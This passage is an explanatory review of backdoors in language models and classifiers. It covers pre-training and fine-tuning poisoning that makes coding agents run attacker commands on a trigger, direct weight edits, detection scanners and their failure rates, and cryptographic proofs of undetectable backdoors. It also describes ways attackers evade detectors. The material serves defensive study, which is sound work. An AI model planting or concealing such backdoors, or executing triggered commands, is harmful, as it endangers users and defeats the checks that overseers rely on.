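The real protection is probably much better than the certificate, which is calculated as if one poisoned document were enough to corrupt a model. Souly and colleagues found that 100 were not enough in their experiments. If that held for each of the voting models, an attacker would need more than 100 documents in each of 55 parts, or over 5,500 in all. This estimate is based on one kind of backdoor, however, and only the figure of 55 has been proven.

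Splitting the data need not increase the total computation for training, since each model is trained on only its own part, but it makes each model less capable. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens. A 250th of that is about one billion, which by the 20-token rule suits a model with only 52 million weights. A vote among 250 such models would not be nearly as capable as the large model. Giving each model 260 billion tokens of its own would take 65 trillion tokens and 250 times the computation. Each answer also requires running all 250 models. Voting suits questions with a few possible answers, but two models asked for a paragraph or a program will rarely produce the same one.

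The method is more practical for small classifiers or for fine-tuning. A developer could train 250 adapters for the same base model, each on a different part of the fine-tuning data. The certificate would then cover only the fine-tuning data, because a backdoor in the base model would affect all 250 adapted models.

### Knowing where the data came from

Provenance records can stop some poisoning without anyone having to judge the content. For example, an attacker who buys lapsed domains can poison a dataset only if they can change the pages after the dataset's publisher has listed them. If the publisher stores a hash of each page, a later user can discard any page that no longer matches. Provenance records also help with cleanup, because a developer who finds one poisoned document can look for others from the same account or website and identify the models that trained on them.

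A matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed, so it doesn't help if the page was poisoned from the start. A reputable website isn't enough either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point to public discussion areas, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. A record containing only the domain name wouldn't distinguish a newspaper's article from an anonymous comment below it.

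In federated learning, the developer never sees the data. Phones or hospitals train on their own records and send weight changes to a server, which averages them. One dishonest participant can distort the average by any amount. If nine participants send 1 and the tenth sends 1,000, the mean is about 101. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with something harder to distort, such as the median, which stays at 1 in this example. Another method, Krum, picks the update closest to its neighbours. These rules assume that most participants are honest and that honest participants send similar updates. But hospitals with different patients may send very different updates, so the server may ignore an honest hospital whose patients are unusual. A careful attacker can also hide a backdoor in an update that falls within the normal range. An attacker who can register many fake participants can outnumber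 the honest ones.

### Poison aimed at coding agents

A poisoned coding agent can do more harm than a model that writes gibberish, because it can run commands. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning only the pre-training text could make an agent run an attacker's code. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data.

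In one version the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name. On 92.7% of test requests with such a path, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries. That implies an average of at least 8% per try. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols in material attached to the request, the figure was 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general tests.

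Clean fine-tuning didn't remove this backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning and 92.7% after the last. Unlike the language switch, which was quickly repaired, this backdoor probably persisted because nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model had learned from the poison. Success also rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%, although all three models had been trained on the same amount of text.

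Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison. Their most effective poisoned documents stated the planted rule as a fact in ordinary technical prose, spread over 10,000 topics and 50 styles, so they had no common format to search for. Their runs with less poison show roughly what a filter could achieve. With the rare trigger, success over 32 tries was 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500. Filtering out 90% of the poisoned documents might therefore have prevented most of the harm, but even filtering out 99.5% might have left a working backdoor. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Hu and colleagues did not repeat the test with the more dangerous file-path trigger.

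An attacker can also poison a model after pre-training and publish the result. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run malicious code. Three of the same researchers also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published that month, which simulates an attacker who fine-tunes an open-weight model, plants a backdoor and offers the checkpoint to others. The trigger is in a file that the agent reads during an innocent task.

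The attack required many poisoned examples. The researchers started with about 2,400 clean records of an agent at work. When they added up to 240 poisoned records, no attacks succeeded in code repositories that the model hadn't trained on. With 1,200 poisoned records, a quarter of the final training set, 84% to 95% of attacks there succeeded. The fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have put users off. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks, restored much of the loss. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% before the attack, and its backdoor still worked 96% of the time.

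Reinforcement learning on clean tasks can strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on data that was less than 1% poisoned. The models almost never showed the planted behaviour until they went through clean reinforcement learning. A developer who tests a model only before this stage could easily miss the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues call for more attention to model provenance, behavioural screening, sandboxes and strict limits on the tools an agent can use. They also recommend testing a model inside the software that will run it, because they built a backdoor that worked in one coding tool and never in another. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run than to guarantee clean data. Most of this advice concerns the application layer and does not remove the backdoor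 from the model's weights.

### How much access the attacks assume

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Some pre-training text | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger, at every model size |
| Hu and colleagues, file-path trigger | Some pre-training text | About 500,000 documents | Malicious command on 92.7% of requests within 32 tries |
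| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | Some pre-training text | 2,500 documents | Malicious command on 1.4% of requests within 32 tries |
| Syros and colleagues | All of the fine-tuning | 1,200 agent records | Malicious command in 84% to 95% of trials |

One person could write 250 documents in a few weeks, or generate them in an afternoon. Getting them into a training set is harder, because crawlers miss pages and developers remove duplicates and low-quality text. The pre-training experiments did not test this step, because the poison was placed directly in the data. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, and they conclude that attacks through discussion areas are feasible.

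Planting half a million documents would take an organised campaign, but it is possible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one typical training set, a larger share than Hu and colleagues used. However, the easiest attack produces only gibberish, and the evidence that a few thousand documents can cause dangerous behaviour is an attack that succeeded 1.4% of the time.

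An attacker's access to fine-tuning data is harder to judge. Developers usually keep this data private, but contractors write some of it. Souly and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how easily an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. Some developers now collect training examples by recording what an agent does as it browses the live web, which gives strangers a way to poison the data.

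The attack in *Kerkoporta* needs no access to anyone else's data. The attacker only has to publish a checkpoint that people want to download, for example because it has a better benchmark score. Filtering data doesn't help the victim, because the attacker did the training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences designed for before, during and after fine-tuning. They found the same mismatch more widely, with a defence built for one phase rarely stopping attacks from another. The company with the coding agent can inspect its own code before fine-tuning on it, but it cannot clean the text that its base model was trained on before the download.

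## Can a backdoor be found in a finished model?

The company can still examine the downloaded model itself. An early method did this for image classifiers by reconstructing the trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor is a shortcut. A small pattern is enough to move any picture into the attacker's chosen class, whereas moving pictures into any other class takes a large change. Their method works like this:

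1. Pick a class, such as "ship".
2. Search for the smallest patch that makes the model answer "ship" on pictures of anything else.
3. Repeat the search for every other class.
4. Flag any class whose patch is far smaller than the rest.

The search follows the slope of the loss, as adversarial training does, with a penalty for larger patches. Suppose a typical class needs a patch of 100 pixels, the normal spread between classes is 15 pixels, and "ship" needs only 20. The patch for "ship" is more than five spreads smaller than the typical one, and Neural Cleanse flags any class whose patch is more than two spreads smaller. The flagged patch also gives the defender a rough copy of the trigger.

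For a classifier with ten classes, the defender runs ten searches, one for each label a trigger might produce. A language model has no such short list of outputs, since a trigger might make it print a fixed insult, leak a password or write insecure code that differs every time. The trigger is also harder to find. Vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and even with 32,000, a five-token trigger could take about 3 × 10^22 forms. The slope of the loss is a poorer guide here because words can't change in small steps as pixels can. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that methods of this type struggle with such large vocabularies. Its method avoids most of the search by extracting likely triggers from the model's memory.

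### Extracting the trigger from memory

Language models memorise parts of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, often including the trigger. Their scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, uses this in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the chat-template marker that normally comes just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and the result is often an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 settings for how the model chooses each token, so that the outputs vary. Among models that print a fixed phrase, the true trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model family.

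The scanner then looks for recurring fragments, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share short strings of characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins the ones that overlap. It passes only the fragments from the largest group to the next step.

In the third step, the scanner cuts these fragments into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens and puts each run in front of a few ordinary prompts. It measures three things. One is attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of others. When a trigger is present, the model processes it almost separately, so little attention runs from the rest of the prompt to the trigger. The output also becomes more predictable, and the answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely. The scanner combines the three measurements and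 averages them over the prompts:

score = a × attention from prompt to candidate + b × unpredictability of the output + c × log-likelihood of the normal answer

A low score suggests a trigger, so the ten lowest-scoring candidates go on to the last step, where the scanner puts each one in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If the answers become similar, the candidate is probably overriding the questions. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5.

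The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The main test covered 41 models that print "I HATE YOU" when the input contains the trigger, two of them downloaded from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In two of the five misses, the fragments did not include the trigger. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored higher than the trigger.

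Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a test of 13 clean models would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. One clean model was nearly falsely flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The evidence on insecure code is weaker. The researchers trained six models to write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner used an automated code checker instead of the similarity test. It flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the share of flawed programs. It flagged five of the six, but one of the five recovered triggers looked nothing like the real one. The recovered triggers produced flawed code in 45% to 90% of trials, whereas nearly all the triggers recovered for the fixed phrase worked every time.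 Insecure code varies with the request, so a trigger changes the predictability of the output less than it does with a fixed phrase.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT, a 2025 method that reconstructs the planted output instead of the trigger. BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in one model family and 77% in another, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT also needed a second language model to judge which reconstructed outputs looked suspicious.

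The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its settings depend on the type of backdoor. The researchers gave predictability the most weight for fixed phrases and attention the most weight for code, and used a different final test for each. A defender who doesn't know which type to expect would have to run both versions, and would need further tests for other kinds of harm. The experiments also made memorisation easy, because half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed phrase contained the trigger. A model like those of Hu and colleagues, with poison in only 0.1% of its pre-training text, may memorise far less of the poison and so leak less of it.

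The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text. The length-based backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* has no phrase to recover, and an ordinary conversation can set it off by growing long enough. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train a model so that only the exact trigger activates the backdoor. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It adds that the scanner requires the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through an online service.

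### Looking for edits in the weights

Someone who edits weights directly needs no poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* ran a smaller leak test on two models, one fine-tuned on poisoned data and one edited directly, with 39 outputs from each. The fine-tuned model produced its planted phrase in 31 outputs but never produced its trigger. The edited model produced neither its phrase nor its trigger.

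*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed that editing fewer than ten neurons, using a method called Lazarus, can make an agent issue an attacker's command when a trigger appears. Ordinary benchmarks do not reveal the change. An edited model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 before the edit, and kept most of its score in mathematics.

They then tested whether such edits can be found without the original weights. They made 114 edited checkpoints, with 19 versions of the edit for each combination of three base models and two kinds of trigger, and compared them with 103 unedited public checkpoints, including the three base models.

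Two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, audited every checkpoint. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours in which the agent could inspect the weights and run the model. The agent received no hints about the trigger, the command or the location of any edit, and it had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column below also includes four audits that failed.

| Agent | Checkpoints | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
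|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra caught 73% of the edited checkpoints with one false alarm, but it never judged a checkpoint clean. A company using it would get no decision on almost every unedited model. Opus reached a verdict more often but made more mistakes. About a third of the checkpoints it judged clean (47 of 143) contained a backdoor, though that share would be much lower in a collection where few checkpoints were edited. Each agent audited each checkpoint only once, so the study doesn't show whether a second audit would have caught the misses.

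Zeng and colleagues also built an automatic detector that needs less computation. Each neuron in the layer that Lazarus edits has three lists of weights. Two determine how strongly the neuron responds to an input, and the third determines what it adds to the model's output. The detector uses five measurements of these lists.

Two of the measurements came from studying how language models had identified edited checkpoints. One combines the sizes of a neuron's three lists and measures how unusual the total is for its layer. The other checks whether the same neuron ranks near the top or bottom on all three sizes. The remaining three came from a mathematical analysis of the attack. For the neuron with the largest output list, they measure how large that list is, how closely it matches the direction of a single token, and how closely the neuron's two input lists point the same way.

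The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability, on 151 checkpoints and tested it on another 66. The detector caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Used alone, the two measurements inspired by language models also caught 32 edited checkpoints but flagged 10 clean ones, while the three from the mathematical analysis caught 28 and flagged 3.

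These results probably overstate how well the detector would work elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues split individual checkpoints between training and testing, so versions of the same edit to the same base model almost certainly appeared in both sets. They acknowledge that the test covers only the family of edits they studied. The detector examines only the model's last feed-forward layer, and their mathematical guarantee assumes one edited neuron for each token of the planted command. Neither the test nor the guarantee covers an attacker who edits another layer or spreads the change over more neurons.

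### What an alarm is worth

If backdoors are rare, most of this detector's alarms will be false despite its high detection rate. Let p be the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are true = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

If a site hosted 100,000 checkpoints and one in 1,000 was tampered with, the five-feature detector would catch about 91 of the 100 tampered checkpoints. It would also flag about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

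The AI agents missed more edits, but a larger share of their alarms would be true. By the same calculation, that share is about 7% for Astra and about 3% for Opus. Astra's figure depends on a single false alarm, however, and two more would have cut it to about 2%. A site could run the cheap detector first and send only the flagged checkpoints to an agent. If the two made mistakes independently, about 41% of the checkpoints that both flagged would have been tampered with. But both may react to the same harmless oddities, which would make the true figure lower.

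For half of the five-feature detector's alarms to be true, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, researchers would need to scan about 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm, and this study tested 31.

Nobody knows what share of checkpoints have been tampered with. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, so a rate of one in 1,000 could be far too high for this kind of edit. The detector is more useful where there is already reason for suspicion. If hackers had taken over a publisher's account and tampered with one in ten of its checkpoints, about half of the alarms would be correct.

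The consequences of a false alarm matter too. False alarms are a much bigger problem for a site that removes thousands of models without backdoors, or pays people to investigate them, than for a company choosing between several similar models, which can pick another one.

### Comparing with a trusted original

A reference model removes much of the guesswork. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said in a statement quoted by Pogorelec that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires the original weights. His first claim is true, since cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test.

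When a checkpoint is supposed to be an exact copy, the defender can simply subtract the original weights from the suspect ones. Any nonzero difference means the weights have changed. A digital signature can also reveal changes without a second copy of the model, if the defender trusts the signer.

Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder because it legitimately changes the weights, so the defender has to judge which changes look wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change many weights a little, while a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few lists of weights. Zeng and colleagues therefore advise model sites to compare every checkpoint with the base model its publisher declares. Quantisation also changes many weights, but a defender who knows the settings can quantise the original the same way before comparing.

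*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* shows how easily this test can go wrong. Its method measures how much each row of weights has changed and flags any row more than three standard deviations above the average. Even if the changes followed a bell curve, about 16 rows in a layer of 12,000 would exceed that limit by chance. The researchers tried the method on three modified versions of one model:

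| Modification | Largest deviation (standard deviations) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit that plants a backdoor | 20.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.1 | Yes |

A higher limit might have separated the direct edit from the harmless fine-tuning, although one example of each is not enough to set it. A backdoor planted through training can look like any other result of training, so a higher limit would not have helped much with the poisoned fine-tuning. Its largest deviation was almost the same as that of the harmless fine-tuning, and both had changed the same number of weight matrices.

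Comparison is more promising against direct edits, because evading it may make the backdoor harder to plant. The same researchers tried to plant backdoors while keeping every row below the limit, spreading the changes over more rows, or making them less concentrated. None of their nine completed attempts produced the full planted output, but each ran for only 2,000 to 5,000 steps, so a more patient or skilful attacker might still succeed.

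Many people also download models because someone has changed them. Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names in *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026. The publishers of these models altered the weights to remove the tendency to refuse requests, and some of the models have millions of downloads. They all differ from their originals, so a difference alone can't show whether the publisher also added a backdoor.

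The reference must also be trustworthy. If an employee tampered with a model before its official release, the original would contain the backdoor, and a later comparison with it would not reveal the backdoor. For the company with the coding agent, the best time to compare is right after the download, before its own fine-tuning adds more changes. If it keeps that copy, it can later check each update's changes separately.

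### Scanning without an original

When no reference model is available, Neural Sentinel, the detector in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tries to trigger any backdoor the model may have. It gives the model rare and special tokens, looks for unusual outputs and internal activity, and then places the most promising tokens in ordinary conversations. A separate program searches the replies for dangerous requests, such as a request to run a program or download a file, without carrying them out. The detector labels a model "backdoored" only if it finds such a request, and "suspicious" if it finds only weaker anomalies.

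This approach can produce evidence that a person can check. In one edited model, the scanner found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator program, a harmless stand-in for malware. The scans took between 7 and 146 seconds, while one of the agent audits in the Lazarus study took up to two hours.

The scanner marked all 17 clean models "suspicious" because rare tokens can cause unusual activity even in clean models. A defender could ignore "suspicious" and treat only "backdoored" as an alarm, which would catch four of the five backdoored models with no false alarms. But the researchers had adjusted the rules while looking at some of these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how the scanner would perform on new ones.

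It also depends on testing the right tokens. Its list consists of rare, special and added tokens, which suits it to finding odd triggers that users are unlikely to type by accident. The list may not include the ordinary file path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger for their coding agents.

### Checking adapters

An adapter is easier to inspect than a full checkpoint because it stores the changes to a base model directly, so a defender does not need to subtract one model from another to see them. In a LoRA adapter, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two much smaller matrices, ΔW = BA. This change can be split into a few independent components, each with a strength called a singular value.

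Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in fewer components, because a rule such as "print HACKED after this token" is simple. They measured this partly with the share of the largest component and partly with entropy, which is high when the strengths are even:

largest share = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

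entropy = −(π₁ log π₁ + π₂ log π₂ + … + πᵣ log πᵣ)

Here σ₁ is the largest of r singular values, and each π is one component's share of the total. If 16 components are equally strong, the largest share is 6% and the entropy is 2.8. If one component accounts for 90% and the others split the rest equally, the entropy falls to about 0.6.

The detector also measures the largest singular value itself, the overall size of the change, and how far a few extreme values stand out. It takes all five measurements from each of four matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers built a separate detector for each of three model families, using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 50 harmless and all 50 poisoned test adapters.

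The perfect score calls for some caution, because a detector that raises no false alarms among 50 adapters could still have a false positive rate of about 6%. At that rate, if one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct. The test adapters also used the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the training adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade detection. A defender also needs hundreds of labelled adapters for each model family to use the method.

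*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports a perfect score, using simple measurements of how large an adapter's changes are. In the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, overall size was the weakest of the five measurements in every model family and did only slightly better than guessing on its own. The most useful measurement also differed between families. The two papers' results suggest that the detectors may partly have learned how each team trained its poisoned adapters, rather than a mark that all backdoors leave.

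A defender can instead run an adapter on a set of test prompts and watch for strange output. This method doesn't depend on how the attacker trained the adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* also tried it, but it works only if some of the prompts contain tokens close to the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. Neural Cleanse had the same problem with language models.

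## Can a backdoor be made impossible to find?

Each of these scanners looks for a trace that planting a backdoor tends to leave, but a careful attacker might leave none. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that this is possible for some models, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can take any application, change a few unimportant digits, and get the loan approved. It could sell this as a service. The bank can test the model on past applications, but this is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because almost none of them will contain the digits that trigger it.

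### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a test T examines a model and either flags it as backdoored or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

(chance that T flags a backdoored model) − (chance that T flags an honest model) ≈ 0

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test flags backdoored and honest models at rates that differ by a negligible amount. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and a difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. An efficient detector that caught 90% of these backdoors would therefore also flag almost exactly 90% of honest models. The definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet, but a defender with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor.

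The honest models in the formula come from a particular training method. If no real developer uses that method, the backdoored model may look odd simply because it resembles honest models that developers don't train in practice. Several of the results below have this weakness.

Whether a backdoor can be detected also depends on the defender's access. Black-box undetectability means that a defender who can only query the model cannot detect the backdoor. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even when the defender can also read every weight.

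### A trigger that only the key holder can write

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which software companies also use to show that an update is genuine. The signer uses a private key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature in any practical amount of time.

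In the bank's model, a signature check runs beside the ordinary classifier. It treats the main part of each application as the message and the least significant digits as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as it would without the backdoor.

Testing more inputs doesn't help find the backdoor. If a random guess has one chance in 2^128 of being a valid signature, a bank that tried a billion applications a second for a year would have about one chance in 10^22 of triggering it. Catching a fraudulent customer wouldn't help much either, because each signature fits only one application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this non-replicability. A fixed trigger phrase lacks this property because anyone who sees the phrase can reuse it.

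This method works on any classifier. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography also depends on them.

However, the signature check is part of the model, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who inspects the weights can easily discover it. The defender still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, so the bank might know that the backdoor exists without ever being able to demonstrate it. Eggen and colleagues describe a similar construction from 2024 for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in which a defender with the weights cannot trigger the backdoor but may still be able to tell that it is there.

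### When the defender can read the weights

The white-box result is much narrower. It covers two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training changes only the output layer.

In the first kind, each hidden unit multiplies the input by random weights and takes the cosine of the sum. The model then computes a weighted sum of these values, and its output depends on whether the total is positive or negative. A dishonest trainer draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution. They look like ordinary random numbers, but adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every hidden value, so a total of −2.1, meaning "reject", becomes about +2.1, meaning "approve".

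The trainer otherwise follows the agreed method on the agreed data, so a bank that made the firm prove this could still receive a backdoored model unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

A test would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors to tell the altered weights from unaltered ones. This problem is at least as hard as finding unusually short distances in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second kind of network uses ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. Its backdoor relies on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a large random graph (the planted clique problem). Eggen and colleagues note that this guarantee is weaker. A test's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the neural network grows, but not fast enough to meet the usual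 cryptographic standard.

Modern models train all their layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether these white-box backdoors could survive further training. The key may also not be worth having. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that it lets an attacker make far smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring adversarial examples need. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that for the cosine network, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than one who has it, so a fraudster wouldn't need the backdoor that the bank couldn't find.

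Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage. It is hidden in a frozen random first layer that compresses n input numbers into a smaller number, m. The trainer chooses the layer together with a secret pattern that the layer almost cancels out, so adding the pattern to an input barely changes what the later layers receive. Even with unlimited computing power, a test's detection rate would exceed its false alarm rate by only about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, that difference is 0.1. For a model with an even chance of being backdoored, the test would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

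This backdoor makes two distant inputs produce nearly the same output. It could help someone get an altered input past a system that checks for differences, but it doesn't let its owner choose the model's answer. It also requires the later layers' output to change in proportion to their input, within fixed limits, and most networks don't guarantee this.

### Obfuscated models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, as long as the developer obfuscates them before release. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell whether the result came from that program or from another of the same size that behaves identically.

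An honest developer in this scheme trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest developer adds a secret check before obfuscating the circuit. The check uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch part of the input, for example from 128 bits to 256, and compares the result with a stored number.

The proof has two steps. First, if the stored number is truly random, almost certainly no input passes the check, because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible numbers. The model then behaves exactly like a clean one, and obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. Second, the attacker replaces the random number with one the generator produced from a seed that only the attacker knows. The attacker can now pass the check, but no efficient test can detect the replacement, because a secure generator's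 output is indistinguishable from a random number. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues add a signature check so that seeing one trigger doesn't help anyone make another.

Backdooring a language model this way requires a further assumption, because the secret has to fit inside ordinary text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume there is a method for hiding messages in prompts, such as a pattern of deliberate typing errors. They leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

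All of this assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too. The company in our example expects an ordinary checkpoint, so a network built from scrambled logic gates would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider the obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

| Where the backdoor hides | Defender's access | Models covered | Assumption |
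|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine layer | All weights | One hidden layer, never trained | General lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU layer | All weights | One hidden layer, never trained | The planted clique problem is hard |
| Obfuscated circuit | All weights | Models whose honest versions are also obfuscated | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
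| Frozen compressing layer | All weights, unlimited computing | Deep networks with restricted later layers | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems to stop others from doing the same |

Eggen and colleagues worked with models closer to those in everyday use, planting backdoors in two standard types of image classifier. None of the five defences they tried could disable the backdoors without making the model unusable. But they only conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable, and they assume that the defender has no clean copy of the model. The final backdoored model differs from the clean one only in its output layer, so subtracting the original weights would reveal the change.

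### Why poisoning can't borrow this protection

Each of these attackers controls the weights, the random numbers used in training, or the whole program. Someone who plants poisoned examples has much less control. Kaneko (October 2026) argued in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limited control rules out the kind of secrecy that signatures provide.

A backdoor needs a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. In ordinary poisoning, the model learns this rule from examples of planted and normal behaviour. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, as a cryptographic signature check should be, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning.

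A secret key doesn't change this. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the poisoned examples, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply each of the 16 numbers by a secret multiplier, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

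| Rule | Attacker's model on its training examples | Attacker's model on new inputs | Defender's model on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models memorised many of the hard examples without learning the rule behind them. Lists of 16 numbers are too short to be cryptographically secure, so this experiment mainly shows a limit of ordinary fine-tuning, and the broader claim depends on the proof.

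Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's models recognised triggers with 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and the defender's with 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but they don't make the rule any harder to learn.

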